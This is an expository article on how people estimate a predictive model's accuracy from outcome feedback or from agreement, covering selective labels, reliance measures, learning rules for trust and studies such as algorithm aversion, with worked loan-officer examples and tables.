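# How people judge a model's accuracy from outcome feedback or from agreement alone

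## What a person can observe about a model's accuracy

Loan officers, doctors, judges and recruiters often make decisions with the help of a predictive model, a program that has learned from past cases and offers an answer to the new one. How far they should follow it depends on how often it is right. They can judge this mainly by comparing its answers with what actually happened or, if they never find out, with their own answers. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied both methods, which can lead a person to very different opinions of the same model.

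A loan officer who screens applications with a model's help can see whether an applicant repays only if she approves the loan, because a rejected applicant has nothing to repay. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, ran into this problem as a graduate student advising a microlending company, when he tried to check a model against past decisions. Repayment records showed who was right when the model had predicted default and the officer had approved the loan, but nobody could tell who was right when the model favoured an applicant the officer had rejected.

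If the officer approves 50 of 100 applicants and the model's predictions turn out right for 40 of those 50, its observed accuracy is 80%. The model may have been right about all of the 50 rejected applicants or none of them, so its accuracy over all 100 could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. The 80% is also not a reliable estimate for the rejected applicants, because the officer approved the ones who looked sound.

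Asking only whether the model is more accurate than the officer reduces the uncertainty a little, because when both would reject an applicant, they are right or wrong together and the case doesn't affect the comparison. The remaining uncertainty comes from applicants the model would have accepted and the officer refused, which D'Amour calls the ambiguous set. If that set has 15 people, and the officer was right on 38 of the 50 approved loans and the model on 40, then over all 100 applicants the model could be anywhere from 17 cases better than the officer to 13 cases worse. Reading the repayment records more carefully would not narrow that range, because they don't cover those 15 people.

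### Why the true outcome may never arrive

Statisticians call the loan officer's difficulty the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes anyone gets to see. Psychologists have long worried about it too. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) asked in *Behavioral Decision Theory* how one could assess the performance of rejected job applicants. They added that acting on a judgement can help make it come true. For example, an employer who trains and encourages the people it hires will see many of them do well, and may credit its skill at choosing them.

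Courts, welfare offices and hospitals also see outcomes only for some cases, depending on their own decisions. A court learns about re-arrest or a missed hearing only for defendants whom a judge released on bail, as *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of a child maltreatment hotline, where staff see outcomes only for the calls they pass on for investigation. In medicine, this is usually called verification bias. Doctors establish the definitive diagnosis only for patients whom they chose to send for the reference test, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes.

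An untested patient either has the disease or does not, and a later test could still show which, but a loan that nobody made has no repayment outcome. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) treats the two cases as separate formulations of the problem. A person judging the model is in much the same position in both, with no outcome to check the prediction against, though only the hospital could fix this by testing more people.

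Delay, like selection, limits what a person can observe about a model's accuracy. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, note that a college that admits a student, an investor who buys for the long term and a matchmaker all wait a long time to learn the outcome. By then the person may have made many more decisions with the same model. Lu and Yin also mention that the people who built the model may know its accuracy but never tell the people who use it.

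Some questions never get settled. *Ground(less) Truth* separates the outcome a decision-maker cares about from the proxy an institution measures. A court cares about reoffending but counts re-arrests, and some people reoffend without getting caught, while the police arrest some who did nothing. Even a judge with complete re-arrest records could check the model only against a proxy. Disputed social questions may have no agreed answer to check against, which is why Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, keep studies of opinion on such questions apart from tasks where accuracy matters.

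### The evidence that does reach a person

Accuracy here means the share of cases in which the model's or the person's answer matches the true outcome.

A person gets the most evidence about a model's accuracy from outcome feedback, where she learns the true answer to each case after deciding it. She can then count the model's errors and notice which kinds of cases it does badly on, such as those with self-employed applicants.

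With summary feedback, a person learns only the model's overall accuracy on a set of past cases, such as 80% of the last 20. That may be enough to decide whether the model is generally better than she is, but she still does not know which four cases the model got wrong. The figure is also a reliable guide to new cases only to the extent that they resemble the old ones.

Often a person can observe only how often the model agrees with her. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the model's answer matches the answer she gave before seeing it. On a yes-or-no question, a match means that both are right or both are wrong, and a mismatch means that exactly one is right, but she can't tell which from the answers alone. To estimate the model's accuracy from the agreement rate, she has to make an assumption about her own answers. A simple formula links agreement to accuracy when her errors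 and the model's are independent, meaning that the model is no more likely to be wrong on the cases she gets wrong than on the others.

Her estimate, however she arrives at it, is the model's perceived accuracy: how often she thinks it is right.

### The standard experiment

To learn how people use this evidence, researchers run experiments with cases whose true outcomes they already know. In each case, the participant gives an answer, often with a confidence rating, then sees the model's answer and gives a final answer. The experimenter then either reveals the true outcome or moves on to the next case. If one group learns the outcomes and another does not, and everything else is equal, the difference between the groups is the effect of the feedback.

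Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, ran an experiment with simulated advisers. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds, chose the box with more dots and marked their confidence on a scale. They then heard a recorded voice give the adviser's opinion and answered again. Half of them heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half heard no tone. Because there were only two boxes, the first group could work out from the tone or its absence whether the adviser had been right.

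Even that second group had some feedback, because everyone saw their own percentage of correct final answers after each block of trials. In this literature, "no feedback" often means no feedback about the adviser, so it helps to check what else participants knew. Someone who knows that she does better than chance has some reason to take agreement as a sign of accuracy.

Psychologists developed the procedure, which they call the judge-advisor system, for advice between people. The advisor offers an opinion and the judge makes the decision. *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) is an early example. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies from 2006 to 2020 and describes the typical laboratory form, in which participants answer numerical questions,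 see the opinion of one or more anonymous peers, and revise their answers. Researchers who study AI assistance later put a model in the advisor's place, as Lu and Yin did with predictions about speed dates. Tsuchiya and Baba now call the judge-advisor system a classic framework in their field.

The experimenter usually also controls the model. Tsuchiya and Baba, for example, used only simple models that got exactly 35 of their 50 test cases right. Real models rarely match so exactly in accuracy, but using models that do lets a researcher hold accuracy fixed and vary something else, such as how often the model agrees with people.

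The procedure differs from ordinary use in two ways. Participants mostly see the advice whether they want it or not, as Kämmer and colleagues observe. They also have to give their own answer before they see it. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses this two-stage design, and also lists an initial decision before the advice among the ways designers stop people accepting advice without thinking. So the experiment may make people somewhat more independent than they are at work. Someone who asks a chatbot before forming any view has no first answer to compare with its advice, and therefore can't use their rate of agreement to judge its accuracy.

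### Measuring reliance

Reliance means acting on the model's advice. The two most common measures are both fractions, which He and colleagues write out in much this form:

- Agreement fraction = final answers that match the model's ÷ all cases
- Switch fraction = cases in which the person changed to the model's answer ÷ cases in which her first answer differed from the model's

Lu and Yin warn in a footnote against confusing the agreement rate with the agreement fraction. The agreement rate uses first answers, so it describes how similar the person and the model were before any advice, while the agreement fraction uses final answers.

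The third measure, influence, is how far a person's confidence or estimate moves toward the advice. Pescetelli and Yeung score confidence in the first answer from 1 to 5. They score confidence in the final answer on the same scale, but with a minus sign if the person has changed sides. The change is the final score minus the first score, and then:

- Influence = average change when the adviser agreed − average change when the adviser disagreed

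Ten invented loan applications are enough to compute everything. The number after each answer is the officer's confidence.

| Case | True outcome | Her first answer | Model's answer | Her final answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | repay | repay, 4 | repay | repay, 5 | +1 |
| 2 | default | default, 3 | default | default, 4 | +1 |
| 3 | repay | repay, 5 | repay | repay, 5 | 0 |
| 4 | repay | repay, 2 | repay | repay, 4 | +2 |
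| 5 | default | default, 3 | default | default, 4 | +1 |
| 6 | default | repay, 4 | repay | repay, 5 | +1 |
| 7 | repay | default, 2 | repay | repay, 2 | −4 |
| 8 | default | repay, 4 | default | repay, 3 | −1 |
| 9 | repay | repay, 1 | default | default, 2 | −3 |
| 10 | default | default, 5 | repay | default, 5 | 0 |

The model is right in seven cases (all but 6, 9 and 10), so its accuracy is 70%. The officer's first answers are also right in seven. Her first answer matches the model's in cases 1 to 6, so the agreement rate is 60%. Her final answer matches it in those six and in cases 7 and 9, so the agreement fraction is 80%. She disagrees at first in four cases and switches in two of them, so the switch fraction is 50%. Her confidence rises by 1 on average when the model agrees and falls by 2 when it disagrees, so influence is 1 − (−2) = 3. If she guesses afterwards that the model was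 right nine times out of ten, its perceived accuracy is 90%.

The officer's agreement fraction was 80%, but it would have been 60% even if she had ignored the model, because her initial answers matched the model's in six of the ten cases. If she never abandons an answer that the model shares, the agreement fraction equals the agreement rate plus the switch fraction times the remaining share of cases: 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Two models with different agreement rates can therefore produce different agreement fractions even among people who ignore both. Tsuchiya and Baba likewise note that the measure only captures whether the final answer matches the model's.

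Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI given that its recommendation differs from hers, and leave it undefined when the two agree. The switch fraction is the natural estimate of that probability, and it seems the better of the two measures for most purposes. But it can rest on very few cases. In the example, one more switch would raise it from 50% to 75%.

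Neither fraction shows whether relying on the model was wise. The officer's switch in case 7, which corrected a mistake, counts the same as her switch in case 9, which introduced one. Seven of her ten final answers are right, as many as her first answers.

Influence reflects changes that the fractions don't, such as her small loss of confidence in case 8, where she kept her answer. But it has a ceiling, so in case 3, where she was already at 5, she could not go higher, whatever she thought of the model.

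When the answer is a number, such as a sales forecast, researchers usually measure influence by the weight of advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) defines it as the change in a person's forecast divided by the gap between their first forecast and the advice. Someone who starts at 100, receives advice of 140 and settles on 110 has a weight of advice of 10/40, or 0.25. The ratio becomes erratic when the advice is very close to the first forecast, so the study excludes cases where the gap is below five units.

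### Why trust and reliance come apart

He and colleagues adopt Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach her goals when things are uncertain and she stands to lose something. Researchers measure trust by asking people about it. Lu and Yin had participants rate their overall trust in the model from 1 to 7, and Pescetelli and Yeung collected ratings from 1 to 50 on several questions after every second block. Both studies also recorded what people did with the advice.

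Whether a person follows a model depends on more than how much she trusts it. If the officer believes the model is right 80% of the time, it makes sense for her to keep her own answer when she is 95% sure of it and to switch when she is only 55% sure, though she trusts the model equally in both cases. A person can also follow a model she hardly trusts because she is guessing anyway or wants to save effort, and a judge who thinks a model is excellent may still refuse to let it make a decision he has to answer for. If the model always agrees with the officer, she will never switch, even if she trusts it completely.

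Guo and colleagues separate a person's belief about how often the AI is right from her choice, in a particular case, between its answer and her own. Either can be mistaken, and the remedies differ. Someone with a wrong belief may only need to see the model's accuracy on past cases. If she already knows that figure and still chooses badly, repeating it will do little. Guo and colleagues instead suggest better incentives, a clearer display of the information, or a design that makes her stop and think.

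## Learning accuracy from outcomes, case by case

A person who learns the true outcome of every case can easily count how often the model was right. But after a few dozen cases, the model's accuracy could still lie anywhere in a wide range, and people may not learn by counting.

### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a model has the same chance of being right on every case, and the result on one case doesn't change its chance on the next. A person estimating that chance starts with a prior, her opinion of it before she sees any outcomes. She can write this prior as a beta distribution, a curve whose shape is set by a number of imaginary hits and misses. One imaginary hit and one imaginary miss give a flat prior, under which every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally plausible.

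After each case she adds one to the hits if the model was right and one to the misses if it was wrong. She can read off her estimate at any point:

- Estimated accuracy = (imaginary hits + observed hits) ÷ (imaginary cases + observed cases)

Statisticians call this the beta-binomial update. If a model gets 14 of 20 cases right, a person with a flat prior estimates its accuracy at 15/22, or about 68%. The flat prior is equivalent to adding two imaginary cases, one right and one wrong, which pulls the estimate slightly below the raw 70%. This update also gives a 95% chance that the true accuracy is between roughly 48% and 85%. If the model gets 70 of 100 cases right, the range narrows to about 60% to 78%. Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many cases.

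The prior matters most at the beginning. Someone who expected 80% accuracy as firmly as if she had already seen eight hits and two misses would estimate 22/30, or 73%, after the same 14 hits in 20 cases. After 140 hits in 200 cases, her estimate would be less than one percentage point from that of the person with the flat prior.

### How many cases it takes to tell models apart

A buyer choosing between two models may want to know whether one is really better. The usual statistical test allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference between equally accurate models, and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power. If each model works on its own set of cases and their true accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the test needs roughly this many:

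- Cases per model ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Separating a model that is 80% accurate from one that is 60% accurate takes 7.84 × 0.40 ÷ 0.04, or about 80 cases per model. Separating 80% from 70% takes about 290, and 95% from 55% about 15.

Few people need that much certainty before they act. If a buyer tries two models on 20 cases each and picks the one that gets more right, she will choose an 80% accurate model over a 60% accurate one about nine times out of ten. If the models are 80% and 70% accurate, she will choose the better one only about seven times out of ten.

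A user more often wants to know whether the model is more accurate than she is, and only the cases where they disagree help her find out. If the model is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, she is right on 60%, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on average in 44 cases out of 100. The model will be right in 32 of those. She can therefore expect only about nine disagreements in her first 20 cases.

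### Correcting the last estimate

Psychologists often describe learning from feedback with a simpler rule, the error-correction or delta rule. The learner keeps a single number, her current estimate, and moves it part of the way towards each new outcome:

- New estimate = old estimate + step size × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong. With a step size of 0.2, she always moves her estimate a fifth of the way toward the outcome. The table compares her with the person who counts, both starting at 50%.

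| Case | Model's answer | Estimate by counting | Estimate by error correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 67% | 60% |
| 2 | right | 75% | 68% |
| 3 | wrong | 60% | 54% |
| 4 | right | 67% | 64% |
| 5 | right | 71% | 71% |
| 6 | wrong | 63% | 57% |

The two learners' estimates agree after five cases, but a single error then lowers the estimate of the learner who counts by 9 points and that of the fixed-step learner by 14. Counting is also a form of error correction, but its step shrinks. The counter moves a third of the way towards the outcome on the first case, an eighth on the sixth, and 1/23 on the twenty-first. The fixed-step learner moves the same fraction of the way on every case.

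A fixed step also makes the order of the outcomes matter. Someone who counts 14 hits in 20 cases ends with an estimate of 68% whatever the order. The error-correction learner ends at 96% if the six errors all come first and at 26% if they all come last. Real sequences are rarely so lopsided, but her estimate will keep fluctuating however long she works with the model. With a step size of 0.2, that estimate is only about as precise as the average of nine cases.

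Counting is ideal only while the model's accuracy stays constant. When accuracy changes, the error-correction learner has an advantage. If a supplier's update cuts a model's accuracy from 80% to 60% after 200 cases, the counter will still estimate it at about 78% after 20 more, while the error-correction learner's estimate will on average have fallen to about 60%.

Another account is that people rely on a few similar past experiences. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* (2023) applies it to repeated choices in which a risky option occasionally brings a large loss. People choose whatever worked best on earlier occasions that resemble the present one, and the resemblance depends partly on the latest sequence of outcomes. In one example, a person on the 64th trial who has just had a loss may have fewer than five similar occasions to draw on, while someone without a recent loss has about 44. Small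 samples often contain no rare events, so if people judge models this way, they will often treat a model that is right 95% of the time as if it never failed. Five cases will include no error 77% of the time.

### Trust over repeated trials

Experiments in which people give a judgement after every outcome come closest to testing these accounts. In *Trust and Reliance Based on System Accuracy* (Yu, Taib and colleagues, 2016), 22 people checked drinking glasses on a simulated production line. A warning light came on when the system classified a glass as faulty. Participants then passed or examined each glass, saw its true condition, and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7. The light was their only information about the glass before deciding, so they had no answer of their own to compare with it.

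Each participant worked with four systems for 30 glasses per system. The first was always right, and the others, in random order, were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The researchers rescaled each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1 and left out one participant who used only the extremes of the scale. Trust in the perfect system reached 1 after 13 glasses. Trust in the 70% system declined steadily, to as low as 0.33. By the end, the order of the trust ratings matched the order of the accuracies.

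People's decisions differed much less than their ratings, and they followed all four systems more than 90% of the time. Only the 70% system ended with clearly lower reliance than the perfect one. Yu and colleagues took this as a sign that people have a lowest acceptable accuracy, somewhere between 70% and 80%. Participants had no good reason to set such a minimum in this task, because they had nothing better to go on than the system. If good and faulty glasses are about equally common, always following a 70% accurate light makes a person right 70% of the time, and each time she goes against it she is more likely to be wrong. Someone with good judgement of her own could reasonably ignore such a system.

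A trust rating isn't an estimate of accuracy, so Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues (2019) asked for both in a later experiment, reported in *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?* Thirty people used seven systems that were right between 30% and 90% of the time, again for 30 glasses per system. After each glass, participants moved one slider to show how often they thought the system had been right so far and another to show how often they had been right themselves. The average estimates of the seven systems' accuracy already differed significantly after five glasses and settled by about the 25th. They were close to the truth for the 90%, 80% and 70% systems. For the 50%, 40% and 30% systems, they were still more than 10 percentage points off at the end, though in the right order.

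No single participant can have learned much from five glasses. But the 30 participants had together seen 150 outcomes from each system by then. Averaging their estimates pools this evidence, so the averages for different systems can differ clearly long before one person could reliably tell an 80% system from a 70% one. The researchers also made the task easier by spreading the errors evenly, with exactly two in every ten glasses for the 80% system. A real model with the same accuracy would sometimes make no errors in its first ten cases and sometimes four or five.

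People who had a fair idea of a system's accuracy didn't always use it well. On a yes-or-no question, a system that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time if the user does the opposite of what it recommends. Yet over the last five glasses, people who put a system's accuracy between 21% and 30% followed it 54% of the time. Across the whole experiment, reliance was about 5 points higher for each 10-point increase in perceived accuracy. Participants also overestimated their own success when they worked with the three best systems.

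How much a late error changes people's trust should depend on whether they count outcomes or use a fixed step. *User Trust Dynamics* (Yu, Conway and colleagues, 2017) examined this, apparently with the 2016 data, since both papers report the same test result for the final trust ratings. Errors changed trust more than correct answers did, and an error late in the block reduced trust less than an early one. The researchers call this slower change the inertia of trust.

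A shrinking step would explain why later errors lowered trust less, but so might the mix of systems. About half of all the errors came from the 70% system, and trust in that system was falling anyway. With a fixed step of 0.2, an error lowers trust by 0.12 when trust is 0.60 but by only about 0.07 when it is 0.33. The effect of correct answers fits neither rule well. It grew over the first nine or so glasses and then declined, although the early growth was not statistically significant. The data favour a shrinking step over a fixed one, but a study with 21 people and a seven-point scale can't settle which is right.

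These averages may also hide differences between people. In *Do I Trust a Machine?*, a 2018 chapter on the same quality-control task, Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues report notable differences between two groups of users.

### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

People usually have some expectation of a model's accuracy before they use it, because model makers tend to publish an accuracy figure. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how long such a figure continues to influence people after they see the model at work. Participants recruited online predicted in 40 cases whether people at real speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. They answered each case both before and after seeing the model's prediction.

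In the first experiment, with 1,994 participants, some people were told that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of past cases, and others were told nothing about its accuracy. All of them saw identical predictions. After 20 cases, a screen showed each participant their own accuracy and the model's, which was always 80%. Paying half the participants 10 cents for each correct final answer had no detectable effect on how much they relied on the model.

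Before the screen, people who were told the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than people who were told 60% or 70%, or were given no figure. The stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation between people in the switch fraction before the screen and 1.4% after it. For the agreement fraction, the share fell from 3.6% to 0.7%.

People would show a similar pattern if they estimated accuracy by counting hits and misses and gave the stated accuracy the weight of 20 cases. Someone told 90% would start with 18 hits and 2 misses, and someone told 60% would start with 12 and 8. After each saw 16 hits in 20 cases, their estimates would be 34/40 (85%) and 28/40 (70%), so the gap would shrink from 30 points to 15. If the spread within each group stays the same, halving the gaps between groups cuts the share of variation they explain to about a quarter, which is close to the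 drop from 6.1% to 1.4%. The comparison is rough because reliance need not rise evenly with estimated accuracy.

The researchers had tested their models on 500 cases. Anyone who gave the published accuracy figure the weight of 500 cases would barely have changed their estimate after seeing 20 more. Discounting the figure so heavily makes sense for a user who suspects that her own cases differ from those the maker tested the model on.

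In a second experiment, with 757 participants, Yin and colleagues varied both the model's stated accuracy (60% or 90%) and the accuracy people saw over the first 20 cases (55% or 100%). The stated accuracy still affected how much people relied on the model when they had seen it get every case right, but the effect was no longer detectable when they had seen it get 55% right.

The stated accuracy had no detectable effect after people saw the model get 11 of 20 cases right (55%), but it still influenced them after they saw it get all 20 right. People had good reason to doubt the stated figure in both cases, because a 90% accurate model would get only 11 right less than once in 10,000 tries, and a 60% accurate model would get all 20 right less than once in 10,000 tries. People may be quicker to give up a figure that is too high than one that is too low, or the experiment may have been too small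 to detect a remaining effect at 55%. The third experiment supports the second explanation. It had 1,042 participants and stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, and the stated figure still mattered after people had seen the model get 55% right.

That third experiment also gives the best evidence that observed accuracy changes behaviour. Participants saw the model get 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 cases right, and everyone saw the same predictions on the last 20. The better the model had done in the first half, the more often people switched to its answers in the second, whatever its stated accuracy.

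A person's own score on the feedback screen seems to matter as well. In the first experiment, the agreement fraction rose after the screen in every group, even among people who had been told the model was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%, whose estimate of the model ought to have fallen. But only 68 of the 1,994 participants had matched or beaten the model, so nearly everyone learned from the screen that it was better than they were. Yin and colleagues found that comparing a person's score with the model's fitted their data better than comparing the model's stated and observed accuracy. One exception was the group told 90% and shown 55%, who did not clearly rely on the model more even when their own score was lower still. Because every participant saw a feedback screen, some of the general rise in agreement may have come from practice or fatigue.

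Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the speed-dating task with 1,224 people and also showed them the model's confidence in each prediction. Before any feedback, a stated accuracy of 90% rather than 60% raised the switch fraction by 5.5 points among people whose model got 55% of the cases right. Higher confidence scores made people think individual predictions were more likely to be correct, but did not reliably make them follow the model more. After the feedback screen, the model's observed accuracy, either 55% or 95%, affected every measure more than its stated accuracy or confidence did, except people's belief that its predictions were correct.

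Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that relying so heavily on 20 cases may be irrational. That seems too harsh here, because 20 cases are enough to tell a model that is 95% accurate from one that is 55% accurate. They are too few to separate 80% from 70%, so a user who reacted as strongly to a difference of that size would often be reacting to luck. Neither study tested a gap that small.

### Judging a classifier from use

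Image classifiers raise a further difficulty because their accuracy depends heavily on the image. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, had 135 people sort 192 distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, clock or truck. Each person worked with one of three classifiers, which were less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate, and learned the true category after each final answer.

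Final answers were on average more accurate than first answers with all three classifiers, including the least accurate one. Users of that classifier must have taken its advice selectively, because anyone who always copied it would have done worse than they did alone. Every group received outcome feedback, so the experiment can't show how much of this selectiveness came from learning the true answers.

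About half the participants also saw how confident the classifier was in each category. With the worst classifier, this display raised the odds of switching by 56% and lowered the odds of a correct final answer by 23%. With the best classifier, it lowered the odds of switching by 30% and raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14%. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the worst classifier's display misled people because its confidence was the least well calibrated, meaning the furthest from its real chance of being right, but they could not separate the effect of poor calibration from that of low accuracy.

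A user who saw 192 true answers could have discovered that the confidence display was unreliable, but only by keeping a separate count of how often the classifier was right at each confidence level. With five levels, she would have had an average of fewer than 40 cases for each. Anyone who wants to know which kinds of case a model handles badly, such as the loan officer's self-employed applicants, also needs a separate count for each kind.

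In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022) looked at how people judge a classifier without being told its accuracy. Their 1,560 participants decided whether faces were photographs of real people or computer-generated, judging 18 alone and 18 with help from an AI system. Alone, they recognised only 52% of the generated faces. Participants who were told the system's accuracy agreed with it more often, which suggests that the others had not worked it out for themselves. This isn't surprising, because even someone who knew the truth about all 18 faces could have narrowed the system's accuracy only to a range about 40 percentage points wide.

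### Partial and late outcomes

Many people learn only whether their own final answer was right. On a yes-or-no question, they can work out from this whether the model was right too, as participants could with the warning tone in Pescetelli and Yeung's dot experiment. With more than two options, they often can't. If a doctor learns that her diagnosis was wrong and the model had suggested a different one, the model's diagnosis may have been right or also wrong.

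Suppose a doctor is right in 70 of 100 cases, and the model agrees with her in 63 of those. In 12 of her 30 wrong cases, the model gives the same wrong answer. In the other 18 it gives a different answer, which she can't check, so its accuracy could be anywhere from 63% to 81%. More cases of the same kind wouldn't narrow that range. Seeing the true diagnosis, as she would have in Tejeda Lemus and colleagues' experiment, would remove the uncertainty.

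Someone who keeps good records can learn as much from a late outcome as from an early one, because she can still match it to the model's prediction and add it to the count, but she has to work without it until it arrives. A loan officer who decides 20 applications a month, and learns after a year whether each loan is sound, will have made 240 decisions before the first outcome arrives. If defaults show up as soon as borrowers stop paying, but sound loans are confirmed only at the end of their term, the earliest outcomes will all be defaults, and a model that approved those loans will look less accurate at first than it is.

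People without records have to rely on memory, and delayed feedback can also make patterns harder to learn. *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (2025) compared people who learned to sort items into categories with immediate or deferred feedback. In one experiment, accuracy was 79% with immediate feedback and 71% with deferred feedback. Most of the difference came from categories that people can learn only by combining several features in a way that is hard to put into words, where accuracy fell from 82% to 70%. For categories that followed a rule they could state, it fell from 75% to 72%, which could have been chance. The participants were not judging a model, but users may learn which kinds of case a model gets wrong in a similar way to the hard-to-describe categories. If so, delay would impair that sense more than it would impair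 their overall count of the model's errors.

### Filling in missing outcomes

The loan officer in the earlier example has selective feedback, because she sees outcomes only for the 50 applicants she approved, 38 of whom repaid. If she recorded only those outcomes, she would conclude that about three in four applicants repay their loans, forgetting that she had turned down the ones who looked worst.

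People seem able to learn from selective feedback without being misled by it. *Constructivist Coding* (2007), by Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, found that people who learned from selective and biased feedback performed no worse for it. They used their general knowledge of the task to fill in the missing outcomes with what they expected, rather than recording only the outcomes they had observed.

This habit can help someone judge applicants and still mislead her about a model. In the example, the model was right on 40 of the 50 approved loans and would have accepted 15 of the 50 rejected applicants. If the officer assumes that everyone she rejected would have defaulted, she counts the model as wrong on those 15 and right on the 35 it would also have rejected. The model then scores 75 out of 100 and she scores 88. No other assumption consistent with the repayment records would favor her more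 in the comparison.

She could be more careful and assume that 30% of the people she rejected would have repaid. Then the model gets 69 right and she gets 73. But applying the same 30% to the 15 applicants the model favoured and the 35 it would also have refused amounts to assuming that its opinion is worthless. If the model can tell good applicants from bad ones at all, a larger share of the 15 would have repaid than of the 35. The model gets more right than she does if at least 7 of the 15 would have repaid.

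Seeing more cases won't correct her estimate of the model's accuracy as long as she keeps rejecting the same kinds of applicants. She will keep counting the outcomes she expects for those applicants along with the outcomes she observes for the others, so she will score the model as right whenever it agrees with her about a rejected applicant and wrong whenever it doesn't. Her confidence in the estimate will grow with the number of cases.

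## Starting trust, early errors and the pace of change

Two loan officers can use the same model, see the same repayments and still disagree about how far to follow it. They may have started with different expectations, or one may give an error more weight than a success. Both differences fit the counting rule, in which a person adds each hit and miss she observes to the imaginary ones she started with.

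### Two changes to the counting rule

Suppose one officer begins with a favourable prior of nine imaginary hits and one imaginary miss, so that she expects 90% accuracy. She may also give successes and errors separate weights:

- Estimated accuracy = (imaginary hits + success weight × observed hits) ÷ (imaginary cases + success weight × observed hits + error weight × observed misses)

If both weights are 1, this is the ordinary counting rule. The table shows what four people would conclude after watching a model get seven of ten cases right. A success always has a weight of 1.

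| Starting expectation | Errors count once | Errors count twice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (one hit, one miss) | 67% | 53% |
| 90% (nine hits, one miss) | 80% | 70% |

If all four think they themselves are right 75% of the time, only the one who ends at 80% has a general reason to prefer the model's answer to her own.

The person who expected 90% and counts errors twice arrives at the true figure of 70%, but only because her optimism and her harshness happen to cancel out. The prior matters less with every case, while the unequal weights keep their effect. After 100 cases with 70 hits, her estimate is down to 56%. It eventually settles at 54%, as this formula gives:

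- Long-run estimate = accuracy × success weight ÷ (accuracy × success weight + error rate × error weight)

Someone who counts each error twice will eventually estimate that a 90% accurate model is 82% accurate and that a 95% accurate one is 90% accurate. More experience corrects a bad starting expectation but not a habit of weighing errors too heavily.

### The same ten cases in two orders

The person who expects 90% accuracy and counts each error twice might see the model make its three errors either at the start or at the end.

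| After case | Errors in cases 1–3 | Errors in cases 8–10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 75% | 91% |
| 2 | 64% | 92% |
| 3 | 56% | 92% |
| 4 | 59% | 93% |
| 5 | 61% | 93% |
| 6 | 63% | 94% |
| 7 | 65% | 94% |
| 8 | 67% | 84% |
| 9 | 68% | 76% |
| 10 | 70% | 70% |

She ends at the same estimate because the rule only adds up hits and misses, and their order doesn't change the sum. This holds for any prior and any pair of fixed weights. But her estimates going into the ten cases average 67% if the errors came first and 90% if they came last. A researcher would therefore find a large order effect by measuring her reliance throughout the session, but none by asking for her opinion at the end.

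The order of the cases can also change her final estimate if she stops before seeing them all. Suppose she gives up on the model as soon as her estimate falls below 65%. If the errors come first, she quits after two cases with an estimate of 64%, and she sees no later cases that could correct it. If the errors come last, she is still using the model after all ten.

The timing of errors also matters if some cases count more than others depending on when they happen. If the first three cases make a strong impression and count double, her estimate ends at 55% after early errors and 73% after late ones. The error-correction learner shows the opposite pattern. Starting at 90% with a step of 0.2, its estimate ends at 89% after early errors and 50% after late ones.

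### Algorithm aversion

In a study of more than 1,100 online workers, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and Gerstenberg (2021) found that workers' beliefs about how well people and AI systems do on a task affected whether they used advice at all. Those who did use it used advice from AI and from other people in much the same way.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence on how people react when a model disappoints such expectations. In its first experiment, 361 people played admissions officers and forecast how real business students had ranked, by percentile, among their classmates. Before the main task, some made 15 forecasts and saw their results, some saw a statistical model's results, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students,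 earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. The same thing happened in three more experiments. In two of them, people ranked American states by number of air passengers, and their forecasts had almost twice the average error of the model's. Across all five studies, 741 people saw both the model's forecasts and a human's, and 83% of them saw the model do better. Even those who saw the model do better chose it less often than people who had not seen it perform, although the difference could have been due to chance in one of the four experiments that allowed this comparison.

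Their loss of confidence partly corrected an overestimate. In the first experiment, the control group thought 47% of the model's forecasts would fall within five percentiles of the actual result, and people who had watched the model thought 28% would. Judging by the bonuses the model would have earned, the true figure was about 18%. In the largest experiment, with 1,036 people, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right. Those who had watched it expected 15, and it got 6 right.

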